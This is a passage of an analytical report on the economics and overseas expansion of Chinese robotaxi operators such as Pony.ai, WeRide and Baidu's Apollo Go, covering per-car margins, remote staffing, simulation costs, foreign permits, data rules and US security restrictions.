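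| Ground staff, cleaning and repairs | 65 | Assumed |
| Parking and mobile data | 18 | Assumed |
| Margin | 0 | |

An extra ride also costs a little in electricity and wear. If that cost is 2 yuan, each extra ride adds 11 yuan to the margin. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change from the Guangzhou example | Margin per day (yuan) |
|---|---|
| 15 rides a day | −88 |
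| 21 rides a day | −22 |
| 30 rides a day | +77 |
| Car costs 250,000 yuan | +36 |
| Car costs 400,000 yuan | −33 |
| Car lasts four years instead of six | −76 |
| One remote worker for 60 cars | +10 |
| One remote worker for 10 cars | −40 |
| One remote worker for 3 cars | −180 |

A car that breaks even at 23 rides a day would lose the operator about 8,000 yuan a year if it completed just two fewer rides a day. WeRide's cars in China averaged 21 rides a day in the third quarter of 2026, according to its *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), and the company still reports positive unit economics in Guangzhou. It must have higher fares or lower costs than in this example.

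James Peng, Pony.ai's chief executive, expects larger fleets to make each car busier. More cars mean shorter waits, which attract more passengers, and the company can then charge more. This is plausible while robotaxis are scarce, but at some point a new car will mostly take passengers from the operator's other cars. Tiancheng Lou, the chief technology officer, also pointed out that spreading the same cars over a larger area dilutes the service.

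Pony.ai has since merged its two service areas in Guangzhou into a single area of more than 1,000 square kilometres. This allows longer, more expensive trips, so the number of rides could fall while income per car rises.

A car driving 200 kilometres a day would cover about 440,000 kilometres over its six-year life. It might last that long mechanically, but Pony.ai is already on its seventh generation of robotaxi, and a new generation could make the older cars uneconomic before they wear out.

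### How many cars per remote worker?

Remote staffing has the largest effect in the table. Raising the number of cars per worker from three to 30 saves 180 yuan per car each day, while raising it from 30 to 60 saves only 10 yuan more.

Pony.ai expected to reach 30 cars per remote assistant by the end of 2025. When an analyst asked which ratio the breakeven calculation used, Wang replied that the company was on track to meet that target, but he didn't give the ratio for those two weeks in November.

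The target also appears to conflict with the transport ministry's guidance, which calls for at least one remote safety officer for every three cars. Pony.ai may be counting remote assistants instead, who Lou said never steer or brake and only offer suggestions when a car signals for help. A city might accept this arrangement, or it might require safety officers as well. If Guangzhou enforced the ministry's ratio and Pony.ai had to hire extra people to comply, the car in the example would lose roughly 180 yuan a day.

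When Pony.ai renewed its insurance policies, the premium per car fell by 19%, to about 40% of the premium for a taxi with a human driver, according to its *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). On the assumed premium of 22 yuan a day, that saves about four yuan a day. The cut is more interesting as evidence about safety, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates crashes. That evidence would be more convincing if Pony.ai published the insurance claims data behind the price.

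Wang doesn't list interest among the costs. A 4% loan for a 330,000-yuan car, repaid evenly over six years, would add about 18 yuan a day in interest, so an operator that borrowed to buy the Guangzhou car would lose money.

### Why a profitable car isn't a profitable company

Unit economics exclude fixed costs, which the company would still pay with one fewer car on the road. According to 虎嗅网, these include research at head office, launches in new cities and expansion abroad. Third-quarter 2026 results show how large these costs are.

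| Third quarter of 2026, million yuan | Pony.ai | WeRide |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 299 | 322 |
| Robotaxi revenue | 119 | Over 100 |
| Gross profit | 53 | 138 |
| Research and development | 403 | 465 |
| Net loss | 914 | 310 |
| Loss on the company's adjusted measure | 328 | 337 |

Pony.ai's robotaxi services brought in US$17.8 million, and the company lost US$136.3 million. More than half of that loss came from a US$77.0 million fall in the value of tradable securities it owned, 凤凰网 reported. The company didn't say what the securities were. Its operating loss, which excludes that fall, was US$68.7 million, slightly less than a year earlier.

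Pony.ai's operating expenses came to US$76.6 million, or about 5.6 million yuan a day. To cover that from robotaxis alone, each of its 2,768 cars would have needed a daily margin of about 2,000 yuan, nearly seven times the Guangzhou car's total daily takings.

Pony.ai says it needs 40,000 to 50,000 robotaxis in large Chinese cities before its free cash flow turns positive. With 45,000 cars and today's expenses, the margin each car must contribute drops to about 124 yuan a day. The Guangzhou car could reach that with 27 rides a day instead of 23, a fare of 15 yuan instead of 13, and a purchase price of 250,000 yuan instead of 330,000. Each change is plausible, but Pony.ai would need all three at once, across a fleet 16 times as large, while competitors try to do the same.

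Pony.ai would also need about 15 billion yuan (US$2.2 billion) to buy 45,000 cars at 330,000 yuan each. It raised more than US$800 million when it listed in Hong Kong in November 2025, but its shares have since lost about three-quarters of their value, so it would now have to sell about four times as many shares to raise the same amount.

Pony.ai's robotaxi revenue includes vehicles delivered to partners as well as fares, and the company doesn't publish the split. If all 2,768 cars had earned the Shenzhen figure of 338 yuan every day of the quarter, fares would have come to about US$12.8 million. Vehicle deliveries and fees therefore probably supplied at least a quarter of the US$17.8 million in robotaxi revenue. But fares grew by nearly 400% from a year earlier.

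WeRide's profitable Guangzhou cars are a very small part of its business. More than 90% of its robotaxi revenue for the quarter came from abroad. Robotaxis in all of China brought in roughly ten million yuan, or about 3% of the group's total revenue, and WeRide spent more than 40 times its China robotaxi revenue on research. It hasn't disclosed how much each Guangzhou car earns.

WeRide's net loss of 310 million yuan was steadier than its loss without share-based pay, which widened by 22%. 凤凰网's *文远知行2026年第三季度收入增长88%，为何经调整亏损扩大了22%？* (2026) explains that employees who left gave up shares for which WeRide had already recorded a cost, and the company reversed that cost.

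Jennifer Li, WeRide's finance chief, says the company has enough cash for more than four years. It held 4.66 billion yuan at the end of September, about 2.47 billion less than nine months earlier. At that rate the money would last about 17 months, so her forecast depends on spending much less. In *单车盈利后 智驾双雄走上双岔路*, 魏蔚 and 鲁芹 (2026) report that she expects WeRide to use about one billion yuan in 2027, have its first quarter of positive free cash flow in 2028, and stay positive throughout 2029. The consultant Zhang Xinyuan told them that Pony.ai's breakeven is better tested because it has held for longer and in two cities, while WeRide's is a short-term result in one place.

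### Baidu's breakeven claim

Lucia reports that Baidu still claims to break even per vehicle in only one market. That market is probably Wuhan, which Robin Li's original claim was about, because Baidu doesn't appear to have announced a second city since.

The company-wide costs Baidu leaves out presumably include building and running Apollo World. Unlike Pony.ai, Baidu hasn't published a list of the costs it counts, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes remote staff or how many years it expects a car to last.

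Breakeven on a normal day also doesn't account for shutdowns. Baidu's Wuhan cars carried no passengers from April to July 2026. If they depreciate at the same rate as the Guangzhou car, each lost about 18,000 yuan in value over those four months. At a later margin of 36 yuan a day, a car would need well over a year to recover that loss.

Apollo Go is tiny compared with the rest of Baidu. At Pony.ai's Guangzhou fare, its 3.2 million rides in early 2026 would have brought in about 42 million yuan, less than 0.2% of the 25 billion yuan that Baidu's general business earned in the third quarter. Baidu's AI revenue for that quarter was 13.2 billion yuan, which is the sum of the three categories in 杨's account: cloud infrastructure, applications and marketing. Apollo Go's fares must therefore be included in one of those categories or reported elsewhere in the accounts. Baidu can afford to run the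 service at a loss for years, which gives it an advantage over Pony.ai and WeRide regardless of how well its cars drive.

### Who pays for an empty car?

A parked robotaxi loses value almost as fast as one in use. The owner bears that loss, so companies have good reason to let someone else own the cars.

| Way to earn | Example | Who pays for the car? | Who loses if it stands empty? |
|---|---|---|---|
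| Running the service | Apollo Go; Pony.ai's own fleet | The operator | The operator |
| Selling vehicles | Part of WeRide's business abroad | The buyer | The buyer |
| Licensing for a fixed fee | A possible form of Pony.ai's partnerships | The partner | The partner |
| Taking a share of revenue | WeRide's contracts abroad | The partner | Mostly the partner, but the developer's share shrinks too |
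| Partner-run service | XPENG's plan for YOYO | Probably the partner | Depends on the contract |

A company that runs its own robotaxi service keeps every fare and can control the quality of the ride, but it has to buy thousands of cars before it knows how many passengers it will have.

Selling a vehicle brings in money immediately, but only once. 虎嗅网 reports that Pony.ai's product revenue rose by 124.5% and its service revenue by 66.0% in the first nine months of 2026, mainly because it delivered robotaxis to partners. If those partners don't order again, the revenue from these deliveries won't recur.

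WeRide sells the vehicle and then takes a share of the income from the distance driven for about six years. In the Guangzhou example, if rides fell from 23 to 15 a day, a developer with a 15% share would receive 29 yuan a day instead of 45. The owner would go from breaking even to losing 88 yuan a day, before paying the developer.

In its joint fleets, Pony.ai supplies the car and the driving system, a ride-hailing platform finds the passengers, and a local company looks after the vehicles. Wang told 每日经济新闻 that Pony.ai receives a share of revenue or a licence fee. These asset-light arrangements let Pony.ai expand without buying the fleet.

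XPENG's partner-run plan for YOYO is similar, but Tingting Yuan, who runs its robotaxi business, didn't tell Lucia whether the partners must buy the cars outright. If XPENG leased the cars to partners for a share of the fares, it would still carry much of the risk that the cars sit empty.

A partner needs to do better than break even. Suppose a taxi company bought the Guangzhou car, paid Pony.ai 30 yuan a day for the software and wanted a 5% annual return on its 330,000 yuan. To cover both, it would need a margin of about 75 yuan a day, which takes 30 rides instead of 23. Higher fares would also be enough, since charging four yuan more per ride adds 92 yuan a day at 23 rides. This probably explains why so many of the asset-light deals are abroad, and why Pony.ai says it is concentrating on markets with high fares. Li says WeRide's foreign business is profitable for both the company and its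 partners, but has published no figures per car to support this.

Partners' promises also vary in strength. *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿，同比增长75.2%* (杨, 2026) reports that Uber and others have committed to deploying more than 4,000 of Pony.ai's cars, but Pony.ai's Hong Kong filing describes a pipeline of more than 4,000 cars abroad still under negotiation. The filing is safer to rely on because securities law holds a company liable for what it tells investors.

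Selling and licensing can produce better margins than carrying passengers. In the third quarter, WeRide's gross margin was 43.0% and Pony.ai's was 17.8%. But the two companies also sell different things. Pony.ai earns about as much from driverless trucks as from robotaxis, while WeRide supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers, a business it describes as relatively profitable.

### Sensors, computers and research

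The sensors and powerful computer that every robotaxi needs have become much cheaper. Pony.ai says the parts of its seventh-generation driving kit cost 70% less than those of the previous generation, with a further 20% cut for cars it builds in 2026. If the old kit cost 100, the new one first cost 30 and now costs 24. The second cut saves only 6, compared with 70 for the first, and later cuts will save even less.

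XPENG saves on sensors by leaving out lidar. If a set of lidars cost 20,000 yuan, leaving it out would lower depreciation by about nine yuan per car each day, less than the value of one extra ride. Across a fleet of 50,000 cars, XPENG would still spend a billion yuan less on sensors. But if the software needed remote help more often with cameras alone, and XPENG had to employ one remote worker for every 20 cars instead of 30, the extra wages would cost ten yuan per car each day and cancel the saving.

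XPENG also fits each car with four of its own Turing chips, which it says together perform 3,000 trillion operations a second. Yuan said the company chose cameras because it believes in larger models, more data and greater computing power. XPENG is therefore moving some of the cost from sensors to chips and research. It hasn't published the price of either, so outsiders can't tell whether its car is cheaper overall.

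Developing the software costs nearly the same for 100 cars as for 100,000. Pony.ai spent US$60.1 million on research and development in the third quarter of 2026, about as much as a year earlier. The year-earlier figure included a one-off US$12.7 million fee for developing its new vehicles, so its other research and development spending probably rose.

WeRide's research spending rose by 47%, partly because the company paid more for outside engineers and cloud computing. The increase would have been larger if it hadn't begun in July to spread the cost of its data-centre equipment over six years, which lowers the expense it reports each quarter but doesn't save any cash.

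### Does simulation save money?

Baidu drives 700,000 kilometres of road tests before it releases a new version, and the cost of that driving indicates how much Apollo World could save. At the wages and prices assumed above, a test car covering 480 kilometres a day would cost about 900 yuan a day, most of it for two shifts of safety drivers. The whole test would cost about 1.3 million yuan, or 1.9 yuan a kilometre. Engineers, test tracks and damaged cars would add to this, but the total would still be small compared with a research budget like WeRide's.

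The computing could cost more than the driving it replaces. At 30 km/h, a simulated kilometre takes two minutes if the simulator runs in real time. If a rented AI chip costs 15 yuan an hour, each chip adds half a yuan per kilometre. Apollo World would then be cheaper than road testing only if each virtual car needed fewer than four chips. Baidu hasn't disclosed how many chips it uses, what it spends on computing, or whether it has reduced its test fleet.

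The simulated distances reported for Pony.ai and Baidu are weak evidence of which company tests more thoroughly, because they measure different kinds of simulation. Lou said in November 2025 that Pony.ai's simulator generates ten billion kilometres of testing a week, more than 14,000 times Apollo World's claimed maximum. But less than 1% of that involves static surroundings, such as generating what the sensors would detect. Most of it tests how vehicles and pedestrians respond to each other, which takes far less computing than generating every camera image and lidar point. Baidu's figure is for a system that generates the sensor data too.

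Cost per kilometre is also the wrong comparison if engineers simulate mostly hard scenarios, and it ignores the value of time. If simulation let an operator launch 500 cars in a city one month earlier, those cars would earn about 3.8 million yuan after charging and wear, nearly three times the cost of the road test. Pony.ai says it took only a few weeks to go from safety checks to public driverless service in new areas of Shanghai and Shenzhen, without training the model further.

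Simulation therefore seems likely to shift spending from test crews to computing, and perhaps to increase the total, while making each release faster and better tested. Regulators will still require physical tests, which limits how much Baidu can cut from its road-testing costs. A fall in Baidu's total cost per software release would be good evidence that simulation saves money, but the company has not published that figure.

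### One million robotaxis by 2035

Morgan Stanley's estimate that China could have one million robotaxis by 2035 depends on these costs. The yearly growth it requires, g, follows from the size of the fleet at the start:

g = (1,000,000 / N)^(1/10) − 1

If the starting fleet N is 8,000, the International Energy Agency's worldwide count, g is 62%. If only half of those cars were in China, N is 4,000 and g is 74%.

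Pony.ai and WeRide are now growing faster than 62% a year, but keeping up even that rate would require adding more cars each year. China would have about 90,000 robotaxis at the end of 2030, and in 2035 operators would have to add roughly 380,000, as well as replace worn-out ones. At 250,000 yuan each, the added cars would cost about 95 billion yuan.

A million cars making 23 rides a day would also need passengers for 23 million rides daily, about one ride for every 60 people in China. At 13 yuan a ride, the cars would take in roughly 109 billion yuan a year. The control rooms would need about 33,000 posts with one remote worker for every 30 cars, or 333,000 with one for every three. At the wages assumed here, 333,000 posts would cost 73 billion yuan a year, two-thirds of all the fares.

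The forecast is possible, but it assumes that regulators relax the staffing rule and that operators find steady demand far beyond the centres of the richest cities. Profits would also take years. Even if the national fleet grew by 62% a year, it would not pass 45,000 vehicles until 2029, and Pony.ai says it needs that many for itself.

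## Where are Chinese robotaxis going abroad, and what stands in their way?

Apollo Go's most advanced foreign market is Dubai, where it runs a commercial service without safety drivers. It also carries passengers without safety drivers in Abu Dhabi, but those rides were free in March 2026. It is still testing or planning in its other foreign markets. WeRide has more cars in the Gulf than Apollo Go, and Pony.ai's technology already drives paying passengers in Croatia. The United States is closed to all three companies, and they are entering Europe slowly, one permit at a time.

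### Apollo Go outside the mainland

| Market | Stage | Safety driver? | Fares? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubai | Commercial service since March 2026 | No | Yes |
| Abu Dhabi | Public service since January 2026 | No | Free in March 2026; unclear since |
| London | Road tests since July 2026 | Yes | No; commercial launch planned for 2027 |
| Hong Kong | Tests on the airport island | No | No |
| Switzerland | Road tests | Probably | No |
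| South Korea | No sign of a public service yet | – | – |

Dubai gave Apollo Go a permit to test without safety drivers in January 2026. In the same month Baidu opened Apollo Go Park there, its first operations centre abroad (Stockwatch, 2026). Commercial rides began in March (Xia, 2026, *Letter from Mideast*). The local partner, Dubai Taxi Company, planned to start with 50 cars in the first year and reach more than 1,000 over the next few years (Dubai Media Office, *Dubai Taxi Company and Baidu's Apollo Go Launch Fully Driverless Commercial Ride-Hailing*). In August the cars also became available on Uber, at first only in the coastal districts of Jumeirah and Umm Suqeim (Cabral, 2026, *Uber and Baidu start driverless taxi service in Dubai*).

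Baidu then widened the service area and doubled its Dubai fleet in the third quarter, according to 杨. The service had started very small, however. On 19 August an official at Dubai's transport authority said that the city's robotaxi fleet had 144 cars, 48 of them in operation, and that they made about 50 trips a day. The figures, in Al Bayan's *دبي تسرّع وتيرة التحول نحو التنقّل الذاتي* (2026), appear to cover the whole programme, which also includes WeRide and Pony.ai.

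Fifty trips a day is about one per operating car, compared with 23 for Pony.ai's newest cars in Shenzhen. The Dubai cars had driven more than four million kilometres for 7,613 passenger trips, or over 500 kilometres per trip, so nearly all of that distance must have been testing or driving without passengers. Very few people in Dubai were taking driverless trips in August, although Xia, who rides in these cars, writes that they are becoming an everyday reality there. The Uber launch may have brought many more passengers since.

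Dubai aims to make a quarter of all trips driverless by 2030. Its public transport, shared vehicles and taxis alone carry 1.9 million passengers a day, a quarter of which is 475,000. The city's metro is already driverless and could account for a good part of that, but robotaxis would still have to grow enormously to contribute much. Uber has committed $50 million to driverless rides in Jumeirah, Downtown Dubai and the financial district by 2027, according to The National's *Uber commits $50m to expand autonomous vehicle services across Dubai by 2027* (2026).

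Apollo Go received a permit for driverless commercial operation in Abu Dhabi in November 2025 and opened to the public on Yas Island, a leisure district, two months later. TechNode's *Baidu backed Apollo Go starts public driverless taxi service in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports that Baidu and its partner AutoGo hoped to have hundreds of cars there by the end of 2026. In March 2026 the authorities called the service commercial, but an executive at AutoGo's parent company, K2, said rides were free to encourage people to try them, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi expands operations for autonomous taxis on Yas Island* (2026).

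London is further behind. TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026) reports that Baidu began testing there on 28 July with Freenow, a European taxi app that the American company Lyft owns, and is also working with Uber. The Freenow tests started in Brent, a borough with both urban and suburban streets. In January, Internet Info Agency (2026) reported a plan to launch services with Lyft in Britain and Germany during 2026. Tessier's *Baidu teste ses robotaxis à Londres avant 2027* (2026) reports that the partners now hope to open in London in 2027 but have not given a date. Such delays are common for driverless services and are little evidence of the quality of Baidu's software.

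Hong Kong matters to Baidu mainly as practice for other places that drive on the left. Baidu announced in 2025 that it would launch an on-demand service in Switzerland with PostBus, the country's leading public transport operator (announcement reproduced by Earnings Whispers). 杨's account of the third-quarter results mentions neither Switzerland nor South Korea, so Baidu probably had no launch to report in either.

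### Where its rivals are

WeRide has more than 200 robotaxis in the Middle East and says its operations there are already profitable, Xia reports. Its main model, the GXR, runs commercially without safety drivers in Abu Dhabi and Dubai, according to Gasgoo's *Robotaxi Competition Heats Up with Push into Right-Hand-Drive Markets* (2026). WeRide also plans a public service in Denmark in the first half of 2027 with GreenMobility, a Danish car-sharing company, if regulators approve. In Hong Kong, it is developing a right-hand-drive robotaxi with the carmaker Farizon and a local bus operator.

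Pony.ai supplies the driving system for a robotaxi service that the Croatian company Verne opened to the public in Zagreb in April. Passengers pay, but the cars had trained operators aboard in the early phase, whereas Apollo Go's rides in Abu Dhabi are free but have no operator aboard. People's Daily Online's *Chinese autonomous taxi technology enters European markets* (2026) reports that Pony.ai is also preparing a pilot in Luxembourg with the ride-hailing company Bolt and the carmaker Stellantis. In September, Pony.ai still planned to start commercial service in Dubai before the end of the year.

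Momenta and Uber opened a robotaxi trial in northern Munich on 18 November. Rides are free, and every car has a safety driver. Gasgoo's *Chinese Robotaxis Expand Overseas, Face Scrutiny from European Passengers* (2026) calls this the first time the German public could hail a Chinese robotaxi through a ride-hailing platform.

Caijing's *曹操出行与K2集团达成合作，计划年内于阿布扎比投放首批Robotaxi车辆* (2026) reports that CaoCao plans to begin tests and introduce its first cars in Abu Dhabi in 2026. CaoCao's partner, K2, is the parent of Apollo Go's partner AutoGo, so Baidu depends in Abu Dhabi on a group that is also helping a competitor enter. XPENG has no comparable service abroad, and it can't start one with its purpose-built YOYO-01 before 2027, when the car is due.

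### Why go abroad?

A robotaxi could take in far more in Europe than in China. The consultancy McKinsey forecasts, according to Gasgoo, that Europe's market for shared self-driving vehicles will be worth $20 billion to $70 billion in 2035, with a fleet of 100,000 to 400,000. If the low market figure goes with the smaller fleet and the high figure with the larger one, each vehicle would take in $175,000 to $200,000 a year. Pony.ai's cars in Shenzhen take in 338 yuan a day, or about $18,000 a year.

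That tenfold gap is only a forecast, and some of the European vehicles may be shuttles that carry several passengers at once. Wages, repairs and insurance will also cost more in Munich than in Shenzhen. But even a much smaller gap would attract a company that makes almost nothing per car at home. WeRide already earns most of its robotaxi revenue abroad.

Gasgoo adds that Europe had about 105,000 unfilled jobs for bus and coach drivers in 2023 and could have more than 275,000 by 2028. This shortage is a better argument for driverless buses than for robotaxis. A car that carries one or two people replaces very little of a bus route, although it might serve a village that no longer has a bus service.

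Companies also want some protection from setbacks in China. After the Wuhan stoppage, regulators froze new permits across the country for several months, and Apollo Go's daily driverless distance fell by about 40%. A service in Dubai doesn't need permission from Chinese regulators to add cars. But at 50 trips a day, the whole Dubai programme was carrying about 0.1% as many passengers as Apollo Go did in China in early 2026, so it could not have made up for the loss.

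There is little evidence that Chinese robotaxi companies face fewer rivals abroad. The three developers that Al Bayan names in Dubai are all Chinese and already compete with one another in China. In London, Baidu will compete with Waymo and Wayve.

### What has to change in a new country

Driving on the left affects more than the car's position in the road. In London, right turns cross oncoming traffic, and cars go clockwise round roundabouts and give way to traffic from the right. The pavement is on the left, so passengers have to get out on that side. For the Hong Kong robotaxi, WeRide and Farizon are moving the steering wheel and redesigning the electronics, the sensor layout, the driving software and the way passengers use the car.

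Engineers could easily create plausible left-hand traffic by flipping their Chinese recordings left to right, though this would also reverse the writing on every sign. The flipped footage would help with the basic geometry of a right turn. It would help much less with predicting whether a London van driver will let the car through, because it would still show how people drive in Wuhan.

Ron Zheng, a senior partner at the consultancy Roland Berger, told China Daily that Chinese developers need local data because European rules, signs and mixed traffic differ markedly from China's. Gasgoo gives Munich's tram tracks, bicycle lanes and priority rules as examples. A car turning right there may have to cross a bicycle lane, where cyclists going straight have priority.

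Simulation can help with some of this:

| What changes | What a simulator can do | What the company still needs locally |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the road | Rehearse turns and roundabouts thousands of times | Tests of a real right-hand-drive car |
| Signs and road rules | Show unfamiliar signs in darkness or rain | Recordings of those signs and a correct reading of the law |
| Driving habits | Try patient and impatient drivers | Measurements of how people there really drive |
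| Maps | Test routes in an area already mapped | Survey drives, and updates after roadworks |
| Climate | Add glare, dust or heavy rain to the images | Tests of batteries and sensors in real heat or cold |
| Approval and data law | Supply part of the safety evidence | Physical tests, permits and local servers |

Apollo World's traffic controls can reproduce local driving habits only if Baidu knows how cautious or aggressive to make the other drivers. It can find out by counting. Suppose engineers want to know how often drivers in Brent let another car merge. The number of encounters they need is roughly

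n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the share of drivers who give way and d is the error they can accept, at 95% confidence. If about 60% give way and the engineers want to be within five percentage points, they need about 370 encounters. Ten test cars that each drove 200 kilometres a day and met such a merge every five kilometres would collect them in a day.

The same ten cars would need about six months for behaviour that a car meets only once in 1,000 kilometres. Baidu could therefore tune its simulator to London's everyday driving habits quickly, but the simulator's rarer scenes would keep reflecting Chinese roads for much longer. A larger test fleet would shorten that time, if the city allowed one.

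Baidu says it has adapted its system to the Emirates' climate, roads and rules. Chen Qiang, who develops its business there, said the country's modern infrastructure and efficient regulation let companies move quickly from testing to commercial service. Dubai's wide, new roads probably help too, so progress there is a poor guide to how soon the same software will be ready for Brent.

### Permits in Britain and the EU

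In Britain, a company can test a self-driving car with little formality if the car is roadworthy and insured and a person is ready to take control. Baidu could therefore start testing in Brent while its commercial launch was still at least several months away.

Carrying passengers without a driver is harder. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 created a permit for automated passenger services, which exempts the operator from ordinary taxi, private-hire and bus law. If the service resembles a taxi, the local licensing authority must consent, so Transport for London could veto such a service in London. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and put the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. Baidu and its partners don't appear to have announced a passenger permit yet. Their target of 2027 fits the government's timetable, but a delay in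 either the tests or the regulations would push it back.

The EU approves the vehicle, and member states decide where it may drive and carry passengers. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles allowed approval only for small series, which for cars means up to 1,500 of each type a year. The Munich trial and WeRide's Danish plan seem far below that limit, but it would matter if a company tried to build a European fleet as large as Pony.ai's in China.

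Germany allowed Level 4 vehicles on designated roads earlier than most countries, but it also sets requirements for certification, operating areas and technical supervision. Momenta has a nationwide test permit from the federal vehicle authority, so the process is simpler than in China in one respect: the company doesn't have to ask each city separately. The permit covers only tests, and Momenta would need further approval to remove its safety drivers and charge fares.

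In June 2026, 18 EU countries declared that they would set up large cross-border test areas and work on common principles for approval, but the declaration is not binding. The UN's Regulation No. 185 could help more once it takes effect, because countries that apply a UN vehicle regulation generally recognise each other's approvals under it. A company might then get its driving system approved once for many markets, though it would still need permission to run a taxi service in each.

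### Data that can't easily leave

A robotaxi records streets, faces, number plates, places and times. In the EU, much of this is personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation, which limits how companies collect it and send it abroad. The EU has not recognised China's data protection as adequate, so a company sending this data there needs other legal safeguards and must show that they work. In May 2025 Ireland's data regulator fined TikTok 530 million euros, largely because the company had not shown that its safeguards protected European users' data that staff in China could access.

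Momenta has been preparing for these rules since 2021. According to Gasgoo, it has invested in data centres and set up local companies and research teams in Europe. This lets it keep European recordings in Europe and train its software on them there. The approach is legally safer but costs more, because the company needs computers and engineers in two places.

China also restricts data leaving the country. Under its 2021 rules on vehicle data, footage from outside the car that contains faces or number plates counts as "important data". Companies must store it in China and pass a government security assessment before sending it abroad. Baidu's engineers in London therefore couldn't simply copy recordings of near misses in Wuhan to a British server.

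Limits on moving footage between countries are a problem for a simulator like Apollo World, which improves with more varied recordings. If Chinese footage has to stay in China and European footage in Europe, Baidu may have to train separate versions, or train in one place and move only the finished model. A regulator might still ask whether anyone could extract personal details from that model, even though it isn't a collection of videos. Generated scenes partly solve the privacy problem because the pedestrians in them aren't real people, but Baidu still has to check those scenes against real British streets.

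China also controls the export of some technologies. It evidently permits companies to run driverless software abroad, because Baidu and WeRide already do so in the Gulf. Giving a foreign partner the source code or training method under a licence could be more sensitive, and Beijing could tighten its controls if it came to see robotaxis as a strategic industry.

### Why the United States is closed

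Companies can't overcome the American rule on connected vehicles with better technology. The rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, bars cars whose connectivity or automated-driving software comes from companies with sufficiently close ties to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. A similar ban on connectivity hardware starts with model year 2030. The software ban already applies, since model year 2027 cars are on sale.

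The rule depends on who supplies the software and who controls that supplier. The ban would still apply if Baidu stored all its data in California and published an excellent safety record. A company can ask for a specific authorisation, but a Chinese robotaxi is close to exactly what the rule was written to prevent.

At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Robin Li said he hoped more member economies would open their roads to commercial robotaxis, according to Eastmoney's *百度集团董事长李彦宏：AI的最终价值在应用层，期待更多APEC经济体开放Robotaxi商业化运营* (2026). The United States, a member, has opened its roads to Waymo. For Baidu, the more promising members are those that neither ban Chinese software nor have a strong developer of their own.

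### Spying, sabotage and safeguards

The Commerce Department said it imposed its ban mainly because it feared that a foreign government could obtain sensitive data from the cars or manipulate them remotely.

Critics fear that Chinese robotaxis could pass sensitive footage to Beijing. A fleet that drives around a capital all day films embassies, barracks and the people who go in and out of them. China's National Intelligence Law requires Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work, so critics argue that a company's promise not to share footage is worth little if Beijing asks for it. China's own rules give the argument some support, because they treat street recordings as important data and single out sensitive areas such as military zones. This shows that Beijing also thinks such footage could be useful to a foreign power.

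Remote control could be dangerous even if an attacker could only stop the cars, not steer them. A stoppage like Wuhan's, caused deliberately during a crisis, might delay ambulances across a city. In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo, tested an ordinary Chinese-made electric bus and found that the manufacturer could reach its battery and power controls over the mobile network and could in theory disable it. The bus's cameras were not connected to the internet, so on that vehicle only the fear about remote control was justified.

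China's government says the United States is stretching the idea of national security to shut out competitors. This argument has some merit. There seems to be no public evidence that anyone has used a Chinese robotaxi abroad for spying or sabotage, and an American robotaxi in London would also film the streets and receive software updates from another country. However, the foreign fleets are so small and new that the lack of known incidents is weak evidence of their safety. Governments also have to decide while fleets are small, because banning a large one would strand passengers and partners.

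Some host governments have chosen to supervise robotaxis instead. In July 2026, Abu Dhabi's transport authority opened a central control room to oversee self-driving vehicles there, according to Emarat Al Youm's *غرفة تحكم مركزية لمراقبة المركبات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي* (2026). Local companies also take part in most of these services. For example, Dubai Taxi Company works with Baidu, and another local firm operates the Apollo Go cars on Uber.

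These arrangements address different parts of the problem. A server in Munich makes it harder to take recordings out of Germany, provided staff in China can't log in to it, but it doesn't protect against a harmful software update. A government control room lets officials find out sooner that 100 cars have stopped, but they can't move the cars unless they have their own means of doing so. A local operator knows the streets and can send people to collect the cars, but it probably can't read the code that drives them.

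The most useful protection would be control over updates. The host country could require a local team, independent of the developer, to inspect and sign each new version before any car accepts it. It could also require the cars to pull over safely when officials cut their connection to China. Inspectors could prevent anyone from changing a whole fleet overnight, though they would not find every hidden fault in a large neural network. Inspection would also slow Baidu's software fixes, which is a serious drawback when a safety fix is urgent.
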